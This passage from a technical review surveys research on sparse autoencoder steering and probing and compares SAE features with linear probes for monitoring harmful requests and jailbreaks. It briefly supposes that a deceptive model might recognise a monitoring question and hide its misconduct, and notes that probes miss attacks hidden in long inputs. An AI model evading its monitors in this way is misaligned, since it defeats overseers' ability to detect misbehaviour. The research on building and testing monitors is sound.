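Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher than AxBench's because they sampled different instructions or because LLM judges are unstable. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini. They also averaged in a different order, which could matter a lot. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, while they average each rating over a concept's answers and then take the harmonic mean.

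Suppose one steered answer covers the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency. Another follows the instruction but ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores each answer 0, so their average is 0. Averaging each rating across the answers before combining them gives 1, 1 and 2, and a score of $3/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2$, although neither answer did what the user wanted. Averaging first can never lower a score, and it raises the score most when a method has to trade off the concept against the instruction.

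This makes the comparison with other methods unreliable, because those methods' scores come straight from AxBench. At layer 31, the filtered SAE scores 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scores 0.401, but ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher with the new judge and averaging. At layer 20, the SAE's best score is still only 87% of ReFT-r1's.

The filter also removes concepts without finding better features for them. Each AxBench concept comes with one feature, so when a feature fails the filter, its concept is dropped from the average. For example, if four of ten concepts have features that score 0.6 and the other six have features that score 0.1, the average is 0.3. Removing the six weak features raises the average to 0.6, but it makes no concept easier to steer towards and leaves six concepts with no feature to steer with. Arad and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 pairs passed each threshold,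 but in their sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features.

The output score is therefore useful as a cheap warning that a feature won't steer. It doesn't supply a replacement.

### Labels from people instead of a language model

A feature may also fail on AxBench because its description covers what activates it rather than what it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built DAFI, an LLM agent that describes the two separately. Among the features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had inputs and outputs that differed in meaning. For example, a feature might fire on "cat" but promote "cute" and "lovely", so a judge looking for cats would rate its effect as zero.

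Choosing features with DAFI also worked better on AxBench than using the output-score filter. But DAFI uses about 760,000 LLM tokens to describe each feature, so describing all the features in a 16,000-feature SAE would take around 12 billion tokens, whereas computing all their output scores would take about 27 hours on one GPU.

Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the posters' own tags as labels instead of automatic descriptions. They then searched for SAE features that matched the tags, using Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32.

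The search starts by treating every feature as a small detector. For each post, it computes the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and the feature flags the post if that share exceeds a threshold. A calibrated F1 score then measures how well the flags agree with a tag:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + k\,FP + FN}, \qquad k = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts flagged by the feature, $FP$ the number of untagged posts it flags, and $FN$ the number of tagged posts it misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. The factor $k$ adjusts the false positives to what they would be if every tag had the same share $\pi_0$, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. Each pair's score is its best over 19 thresholds.

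Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false positives heavily. Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball", so $k$ is about 10. Feature A flags 80 of them and 20 other posts, while feature B flags 50 of them and one other post. A scores higher on ordinary F1, by 0.80 to 0.66, but B scores higher on calibrated F1, by 0.62 to 0.42. The researchers think calibration helps because people rarely tag a topic that they mention only in passing, and features that respond when a topic takes up much of the post do better under a strict score.

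The method then keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs among those where the tag appears on at least 50 posts and the feature's output score is at least 0.001.

Jørgensen and Hansen steered the model by clamping each feature at 20 strengths, and collected answers to 20 instructions. They chose the strength for each pair by cross-validation, repeatedly picking it on 15 instructions and scoring it on the other five. They say AxBench used a single strength for all features, but AxBench also tuned the strength for each concept, so this tuning probably explains little of the improvement.

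On several forums, the SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning, which had scored 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31. That is three to four times AxBench's SAE scores, though still below prompting. The researchers also reran the test with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia descriptions and got results largely consistent with AxBench's, so their higher scores, unlike Arad and colleagues', probably don't come from a more generous test.

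One successful answer shows what a score of 1.5 can look like. When the model was steered with an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

### What the matched labels leave open

The pipeline starts with features, looks for tags that fit them and keeps the 50 best matches. This shows that an SAE contains some features with accurate labels and strong effects. But users start with a concept they want to steer towards, and the pipeline's scores don't show how often an SAE has a feature that works for a given concept. AxBench also started from features, but it kept the ones whose labels fitted badly. The pipeline's tags are mostly topics, such as baseball or dinosaurs, which may be easier to find in an SAE than a behaviour such as flattery.

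The comparison with LoRA has a similar weakness, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the tags. Prompting scored clearly higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because the model handles simple labels better. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too. It was also a weak baseline, since better tuning later raised its score on the 2B model sharply.

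Easier labels can't explain everything, though, because they should have raised the concept ratings for steering and prompting together. Instead, the gap between the two mostly closed. This is good evidence that the tags describe what the features do, and it means that steering still trails prompting mainly in fluency and following the instruction. For example, when a "China" feature was active, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and doubt that it suits production use.

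The title of their paper claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the pipeline needs labelled posts, which could also be used to compute a difference in means for each tag. The paper doesn't compare the SAE with difference in means on those tags. It relies instead on AxBench's published scores for difference in means, which come from other concepts and layers.

Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which fits poorly with the claim that choosing output features matters most. Even without that filter, the pipeline's features steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions. So some of the improvement comes from selecting features only by when they activate, which Arad and colleagues considered a poor guide. The two findings may be compatible because their input score uses the single token where a feature is strongest,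 while the calibrated F1 depends on how much of a post the feature covers. A feature that stays active throughout posts about baseball is more likely to represent the topic than a single word.

The result also hasn't carried over to a second model. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the pipeline on Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs but couldn't steer the model well.

### Steering with many features

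AxBench and both replies to it steer with one feature at a time. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that combine many features. These methods rank features by how differently they activate on labelled positive and negative examples of a behaviour, then add the top ones together. The paper tested these methods on changing the sentiment of a text, avoiding toxic text, and handling conflicts between knowledge sources.

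The study included a difference in means and a probe direction as dense baselines. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of the difference in means and the best of four SAE selection rules.

| Model and task | Difference in means | Best SAE rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 70.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, avoiding toxicity | 67.9 | 80.8 |
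| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, avoiding toxicity | 70.8 | 73.8 |

The SAE rules win five of the six comparisons, which this time started from the user's goal. Taking the best of four rules favors the SAE somewhat, because no single rule was best throughout. The study also includes no equivalent of the trained vectors that did much better than difference in means on AxBench.

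Ranking features one by one still misses useful ones. Liu, Wang and Zou replaced half of the top 100 features with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, and some of the new sets steered better than the original. They attribute this to feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several features and some of them rank low. Their method, NIFS, therefore adds features whose decoder directions are close to that of a top-ranked feature and gives less weight to more distant ones.

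On Gemma-2-2B, this raised success rates by 0.02 to 4.2 percentage points, and by less than two points in 11 of 12 cases. The neighbours weren't always related in meaning. The second-ranked feature in the toxicity task concerned values in relationships, but the neighbours NIFS found for it concerned women's health at work and programming errors.

### Predicting how a feature will steer

Neighbouring features also help to predict how strongly a feature needs to be steered. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, took features that were more active on harmful prompts and looked for the lowest strength at which each raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's neighbour density, its average cosine similarity to the 50 closest decoder directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and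 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Features in crowded regions needed less steering strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the strongest result, and −0.288 at the same layer of the 2B model. Geometry also helped separate easily steered features from hard ones, with AUROCs from 0.610 to 0.822, but a regression on the Gemma models explained at most 7% of the variance in the strength needed. The relationship between crowding and strength disappeared at layer 24 of the 2B model, close to the output, and among the Qwen3-8B features that responded to steering.

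The likely reason is that steering along one direction also pushes the activation along similar ones. If two unit directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, adding 10 times the first moves the activation by 2 along the second. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. Steering an easily steered feature may therefore also steer a cluster of refusal features, making it less precise than its label suggests. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work.

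Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured stability and collateral for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently a feature changes next-token scores in the same direction across contexts. Collateral is the number of features that change in a later layer, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan trained a regression to predict both from properties such as decoder geometry and activation patterns, then used it to pick clean and messy features from a held-out group.

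| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral: clean | Collateral: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2-small, a model from 2019, improved significantly on both measures. Pythia improved only on stability, while Gemma and Llama improved only on collateral. For Gemma, the model used for most of the AxBench results, collateral fell by just 4%.

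In GPT-2-small, the best single predictor of a feature's side effects was how crowded its neighbourhood was, which correlated at 0.466 with the number of later features that changed. If the same holds in larger models, the features that Khan and colleagues found easiest to steer may also have the most side effects. But the best predictor differed between models, so a developer can't assume that it will hold. Duan's regression also has to be trained on features whose side effects have already been measured, so each new model needs a round of steering experiments before screening can begin.

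## Sparse autoencoder probes on scarce, unbalanced and noisy data

On AxBench, linear probes detected concepts slightly better than the best SAE features, but every probe had 144 labelled examples, half of them positive. A developer who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have far fewer examples, with hardly any positives and some wrong labels. SAEs could plausibly help in that case because their features often match real concepts. When there are few examples, many directions separate the training data by accident, and a probe limited to a handful of SAE features has fewer ways to fit the data by accident.

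Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets and found no condition in which SAEs helped on average. Studies from Anthropic and OpenAI had more favorable results. Much of the difference depends on how a probe combines activations across a text's tokens.

### Building a probe from SAE features

Each dataset asks a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. They took the activation of each text's last token at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best, and passed it through SAEs with between 16,000 and 1 million features. Then they compared each feature's average on the positive and negative training examples:

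$$s_i = \big|\,\text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(f_i \mid \text{negative})\,\big|$$

They kept the 16 or 128 features with the highest $s_i$ and trained a linear probe on those features alone.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this rule favors features with large values. A feature that averages 12 on positives and 10 on negatives scores 2. A feature that is 1 on every positive and 0 on every negative scores only 1, even though it separates them perfectly. In practice, the flaw matters mainly for probes with fewer than about 32 features, because larger probes have room for both kinds.

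The SAE probes competed with five methods that use the raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe
- logistic regression on the activations' main directions of variation
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

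If researchers try enough SAE probes on a dataset, one of them may beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who already has the five baselines and adds SAE probes to the set. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and then uses it on the test data. The value of the SAE probes is

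$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines and SAEs}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick from baselines})$$

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.88 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. With only the baselines, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets 0.88. If the SAE probe is added, the practitioner picks it instead and gets 0.86, so $\Delta = -0.02$. If the SAE probe had scored 0.89 on validation data, the practitioner would have kept logistic regression and $\Delta$ would be 0.

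The researchers call this test the "quiver of arrows". The test can be slightly unfair to SAEs, because each extra probe is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression when the researchers compared the two directly.

The test works only if the validation data resemble the test data. They don't when the labels are noisy or the test data are of a different kind, so the researchers compared one SAE probe with logistic regression in those two conditions.

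| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slight fall in AUROC when SAE probes joined the set |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | SAE probe worse on average |
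| Covariate shift | Changed language, names or style in 8 datasets | SAE probe often worse |

The standard result is weak evidence on its own, because many of the datasets are easy. Logistic regression already scored at least 0.99 on 21 of the 46 datasets for which the paper lists separate scores, so SAE probes had almost no room to improve on those.

With very little data, most methods get a perfect validation score, so the selection step doesn't work. The researchers broke ties in favor of the SAE probes, so at the smallest sizes the practitioner usually ended up with one. This brought no gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers repeated every condition except covariate shift and again found no improvement from SAEs.

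A safety team might have a few confirmed cases of misbehaviour and thousands of ordinary transcripts, a more extreme imbalance than 5% positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation using spam emails and a test of honesty. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all available negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of their five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The gain fell to 0.012 when they tested the email probes on spam text messages.

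### A feature that only worked in English

Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why SAE probes performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data. One dataset asks whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test data into French, its AUROC was only 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

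They also tested whether the probes relied on irrelevant features. For three datasets, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank a probe's eight features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another but did not help on the third. Both gains were small compared with the drop caused by the changed data, so the relevant features themselves seem to have been too narrow.

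### Checks from 2026

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar weakness in detectors of malicious prompts. He tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.912 and the SAE probe 0.838. The two probes used different layers, but a raw-activation probe at the SAE's layer was slightly more accurate than the original one, so the difference in layers probably doesn't explain the gap.

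Better SAEs haven't closed the gap so far. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The newer design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

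On real datasets, it can be unclear whether a low score comes from the SAE or from a badly defined concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Supervised probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88, so SAEs lose some information that is present in the activations. However, the probes trained on 2 million activations with perfect labels, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when labels are scarce.

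### How pooling can decide the ranking

The main tests by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, but the evidence for a concept may be anywhere in a text. Pooling turns the values from all tokens into one input for the classifier. The simplest methods use the last token's values, or the mean or maximum over all tokens.

Suppose a model's activations have two entries, and the first minus the second measures how threatening a token is. An SAE feature computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. Here are two invented four-token messages:

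| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: activation | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Threat: SAE feature | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless: activation | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Harmless: SAE feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling gives the classifier these inputs:

| Pooling | Activation: threat | Activation: harmless | SAE feature: threat | SAE feature: harmless |
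|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | (1.25, 1.25) | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Maximum | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Neither probe can distinguish the messages from the last token alone. With the mean or the maximum, only the SAE probe can. The maximum fails on raw activations because it is taken separately for each entry, so it combines the 3 from token 2 with the 3 from token 3 and loses the difference between the entries. The SAE feature measures that difference at each token, before pooling.

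Attention pooling gives the raw probe the same opportunity. It learns one direction $q$ that decides how much weight each token gets and another, $v$, that scores the tokens:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{h_j \cdot q}}$$

If training produces $q = v = (1, -1)$, the threat's tokens have values of 0, 3, −3 and 0. The second token gets 91% of the weight, so the threat scores about 2.7, while the harmless message scores 0. The raw probe now also separates the messages, so the SAE's apparent advantage came entirely from how the baseline pooled tokens.

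Another pooling method, used by one probe in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), is to score every token, average the scores within 16-token windows and take the highest average. This keeps a short threatening passage from being diluted by the rest of a long text, and it gives a single odd token less influence than taking the highest token score would.

### How the SAE wins shrank

Kantamneni and colleagues saw the same reversal on real data. Last-token SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of a random sample of datasets. When the SAE probes took the maximum over tokens and the baseline stayed the same, they beat the baseline on 19.6%. The researchers then added attention pooling to the baselines and used validation data to choose the pooling for each method, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

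They describe the sample as 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 with published scores. The rates therefore depend on a handful of datasets. Here are some where pooling mattered:

| Dataset | Last-token raw probe | Best SAE probe | Attention-pooled raw probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sad tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
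| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Texts on digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The SAE column gives the highest test score among six SAE probes, which biases the comparison in the SAEs' favor. On the first three datasets, the SAE probe beats the raw probe only when the raw probe can't use the whole text. On the last two, the SAE probe wins even against a raw probe that uses the whole text.

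### Evidence in favor of SAE probes

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., October 2024) reports preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about bioweapons. The team trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either SAE features or raw activations. With maximum pooling, SAE features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on other synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. SAE features had their clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where the SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier scored 0.90.

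Kantamneni and colleagues object that this was a single task and that the raw baseline took the maximum of each entry, the method that fails in the toy example. But Bricken and colleagues found that maximum pooling improved raw activations too on the synthetic prompts, so the choice wasn't obviously bad for their data. Unlike public SAEs, theirs had extra training for the task, on biology text, which improved the results on every test set except the human-written one.

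In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (April 2025), Tillman and Mossing ran a broader test at OpenAI on GPT-4o, a commercial model. Their SAE had 512,000 features. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Maximum-pooled SAE probes generally beat raw last-token probes, except on sentiment with little training data, where using only the last token improved the SAE probe. They suggest that the last token of a review already sums up its sentiment, so including the other tokens mostly adds noise.

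Raw probes did worse when they took the maximum of the activations or averaged activation vectors scaled to equal length. But the study didn't include an attention-pooled raw probe, the baseline that removed more than half of the SAE wins in the earlier study. Its results show that an SAE is a good way to collect evidence from many tokens, but not that it is better than a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

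The two studies also had different results on unfamiliar languages. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, the SAE probes generalised worse than raw last-token probes, whereas Bricken and colleagues had their best result on translated prompts. This may be partly because Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE without task-specific data.

Pooling probably doesn't explain all the disagreements. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the published studies also differ in features, classifiers and baselines, and calls for a study that changes one of these at a time. Max pooling also isn't always the best choice for SAEs, as *AbsTopK* (2025) found that mean pooling worked slightly better on 35 classification tasks.

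### Reading a probe's features to find bad data

Even when an SAE probe is no more accurate than a probe on raw activations, its features can show what it has learned. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their SAE classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. When they added three such instructions separately to each of 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. The raw-activation classifier made the same mistake, so the SAE had exposed a weakness in the training data that affected both classifiers.

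For comparison, they looked for weaknesses using the individual raw entries with the largest weights. This suggested phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often. But single entries usually mean little, so this was a weak alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better alternative on a dataset of human and AI-written texts. They had learned from an SAE feature that a classifier could exploit punctuation, because the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation.

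SAE features also revealed labelling errors in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those examples, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a 128-feature SAE probe, which agreed with it considerably more often than logistic regression did. The three methods had about the same accuracy overall, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It could still be useful for picking out labels to check by hand.

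### Asking the model a question first

The method that helped most in Tillman and Mossing's study, prompted probing, didn't use an SAE. They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and probed the last token before the model answered. They suggest that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token, which would serve the same purpose as pooling.

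Prompted probes did best when training data were scarce and were about as good as SAE probes when data were plentiful. They also matched or beat ordinary last-token probes in all four tests on different kinds of data, while SAE probes sometimes did worse. Combining prompts with SAEs improved results little further.

A developer could also skip the probe and compare how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No". This was a strong baseline that needed no labels, but with enough training data the probes beat it, especially at detecting wrong factual answers. Prompted probing takes extra compute because the model has to process the question. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a deceptive model might recognise the question and hide its misconduct, whereas a probe that adds no text can't alert it.

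David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of the question improves probe performance. They trained probes to detect malicious prompts in three open models and scored them on datasets left out of training. The table shows the change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding no text.

| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
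| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking the model to choose between A and B, without explaining what they meant, worked about as well as naming the real categories. But naming the categories helped the probes catch more attacks when they could flag only 1% of harmless prompts. The gains were small on Qwen, where the ordinary probe already had little room to improve.

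Added text also helped probes that use the whole prompt. With attention pooling, it raised AUROC by an average of 0.008 to 0.023, depending on the model.

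## Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

People who want dangerous help from a chatbot keep finding new ways to disguise their requests, so a monitor that screens requests has to detect harmful ones in forms its developers never collected. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used this problem to judge whether SAEs deserved further research. Dense probes, the ordinary kind that use the whole activation, detected harmful requests in new disguises almost perfectly. Probes built on a few SAE features did worse, although the team had expected them to do better. This and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

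A probe that scores almost perfectly on short prompts can still be an unreliable monitor. In later tests, simple probes missed nearly every attack buried in a very long input, and many lie-detection probes responded to something other than lying.

### New disguises and harmless lookalikes

The probes had to detect whether a user's request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

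Smith and colleagues then made both groups harder to recognise. They disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, text that can get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. These harmless requests are hard negatives, like the ones in AxBench.

| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
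|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | A second set of harmful requests, prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Disguises | Four jailbreaks: role-play scenarios and an added string of text | Two other jailbreaks |
| Harmless lookalikes | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

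Where the team could choose between weaker and stronger jailbreaks, it trained on the weaker ones, which made the test harder. The test changes the sources, disguises and lookalikes at once, so readers can't tell which change caused a drop in a probe's score.

The probes read layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Taking the maximum over all tokens worked best, but reading only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Pooling made less difference here than in several of the earlier comparisons. The researchers suspect that the model already gathers the evidence of harm at that last token.

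### Why a few features should have been enough

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and disappears on new examples of the same kind. A spurious correlation holds throughout the original data but fails elsewhere. In an early version of their dataset, for instance, only the harmless requests contained questions, so a question mark predicted that a request was harmless. True signal still holds when the data change.

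Both types of probe classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, so noise wasn't a problem with 4,046 examples. Their scores on unfamiliar data therefore depended on how much each relied on true signal rather than spurious correlations.

The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have a feature for each. A probe limited to a few features would then use these and leave out weak cues such as formatting. A dense probe can give some weight to every cue that helps on the training data, so they expected it, rather than the sparse probe, to fail on new data.

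### The dense probe generalised and the sparse ones didn't

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single feature couldn't separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution test. Choosing features by their difference in means or by a sparse regression gave similar results.

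The team suspected that the SAEs were poorly suited to the task. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe overall, though the best single feature came close to the probe in some cases. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did no better, and neither did adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data.

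The dense probe already scored above 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a visible margin. The experiment could therefore only test whether SAE probes match a dense probe that works, and it provides little evidence about cases where the dense probe fails. The SAEs also helped the dense probe somewhat, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove spurious differences in the data, such as the question marks.

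The dense probe may have done so well because disguising a harmful request can stop a model from refusing without removing the internal signals of harm that a probe detects. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that such signals can persist in two other models, both Llama chat models, even when a jailbreak succeeds.

### Probing the reconstruction

A sparse probe can fail because the SAE lost the relevant information or because the information is spread over too many features. To find out which, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of the original activation $h$. Using the reconstruction formula from the first section, the probe computes

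$$w \cdot \hat h = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Each feature gets the weight $w \cdot d_i$, so the probe can use every active feature instead of only a few. If this probe still does worse than a probe on $h$, the SAE must have lost or distorted information that matters for detection.

The table shows how far the AUROC fell when the probe used the reconstruction.

| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out-of-distribution test |
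|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the out-of-distribution test, the reconstruction probes scored about 0.95 and 0.96. They misordered roughly one pair in 20 or 25, while the dense probe misordered fewer than one in 1,000. Fine-tuning closed only about a fifth of this gap, compared with about half of the gap for sparse probes. It probably helped more by concentrating the signal in fewer features than by preserving more of it.

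An SAE can lose a useful signal because it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation. Suppose each active feature adds 1 to the loss, the topic of a request moves the activation by 4 along one direction, and harmful intent moves it by 0.5 along another. Leaving out the topic would add $4^2 = 16$ to the squared error, more than the 1 added by a feature, so training keeps a feature for it. Leaving out harmful intent would add only $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so training drops it. A probe on the original activation can still use the harmful-intent direction if harmless requests vary much less than 0.5 along it.

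This doesn't explain why the loss was so much larger on unfamiliar data. The training data may have contained several cues for harm, only some of which the SAE preserved. Those cues would be enough until harmful requests took a new form that lacked them. Alternatively, the SAE may reconstruct activations from unusual prompts less accurately because it was trained on little similar text. A probe on the SAE's reconstructions gives the same result in both cases, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

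Lost information is only one explanation Smith and colleagues consider for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give disappointing results. The SAE may contain the right concepts but represent them messily. It may also represent the spurious cues as cleanly as the real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. The researchers think several of these explanations are true.

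One reader objected that the study started from a human concept of harm and looked for it in the model. If the model's concept differs slightly, a perfect SAE would contain the model's version and still lose to a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse. This is a fair defence of SAEs as a way to study models, but a monitor has to match the human definition of harm.

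### The decision to give SAEs lower priority

The team called its probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing course. It also considered negative results from other groups, including AxBench on steering, the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, and another study on making models unlearn information. SAEs had some successes against clear baselines, but Smith and colleagues judged that most came from niche or contrived settings. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, compelling examples shouldn't be so hard to find.

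They therefore decided to move away from basic SAE research "for the moment" and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour in models, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. They also advised other researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

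Their evidence best supports the narrower part of this judgement. On one model and one well-labelled task, an SAE was a worse way to build a monitor than a linear probe, which needs much less compute. Judging whether SAEs are useful for exploration requires a different kind of evidence, because in that case nobody has labels to train a probe on.

### SAEGuardBench

A newer benchmark found the same ranking on more models. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. The paper is a preprint of a small project by a single author at Texas Tech University, so its numbers deserve more caution than those of the larger studies.

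| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
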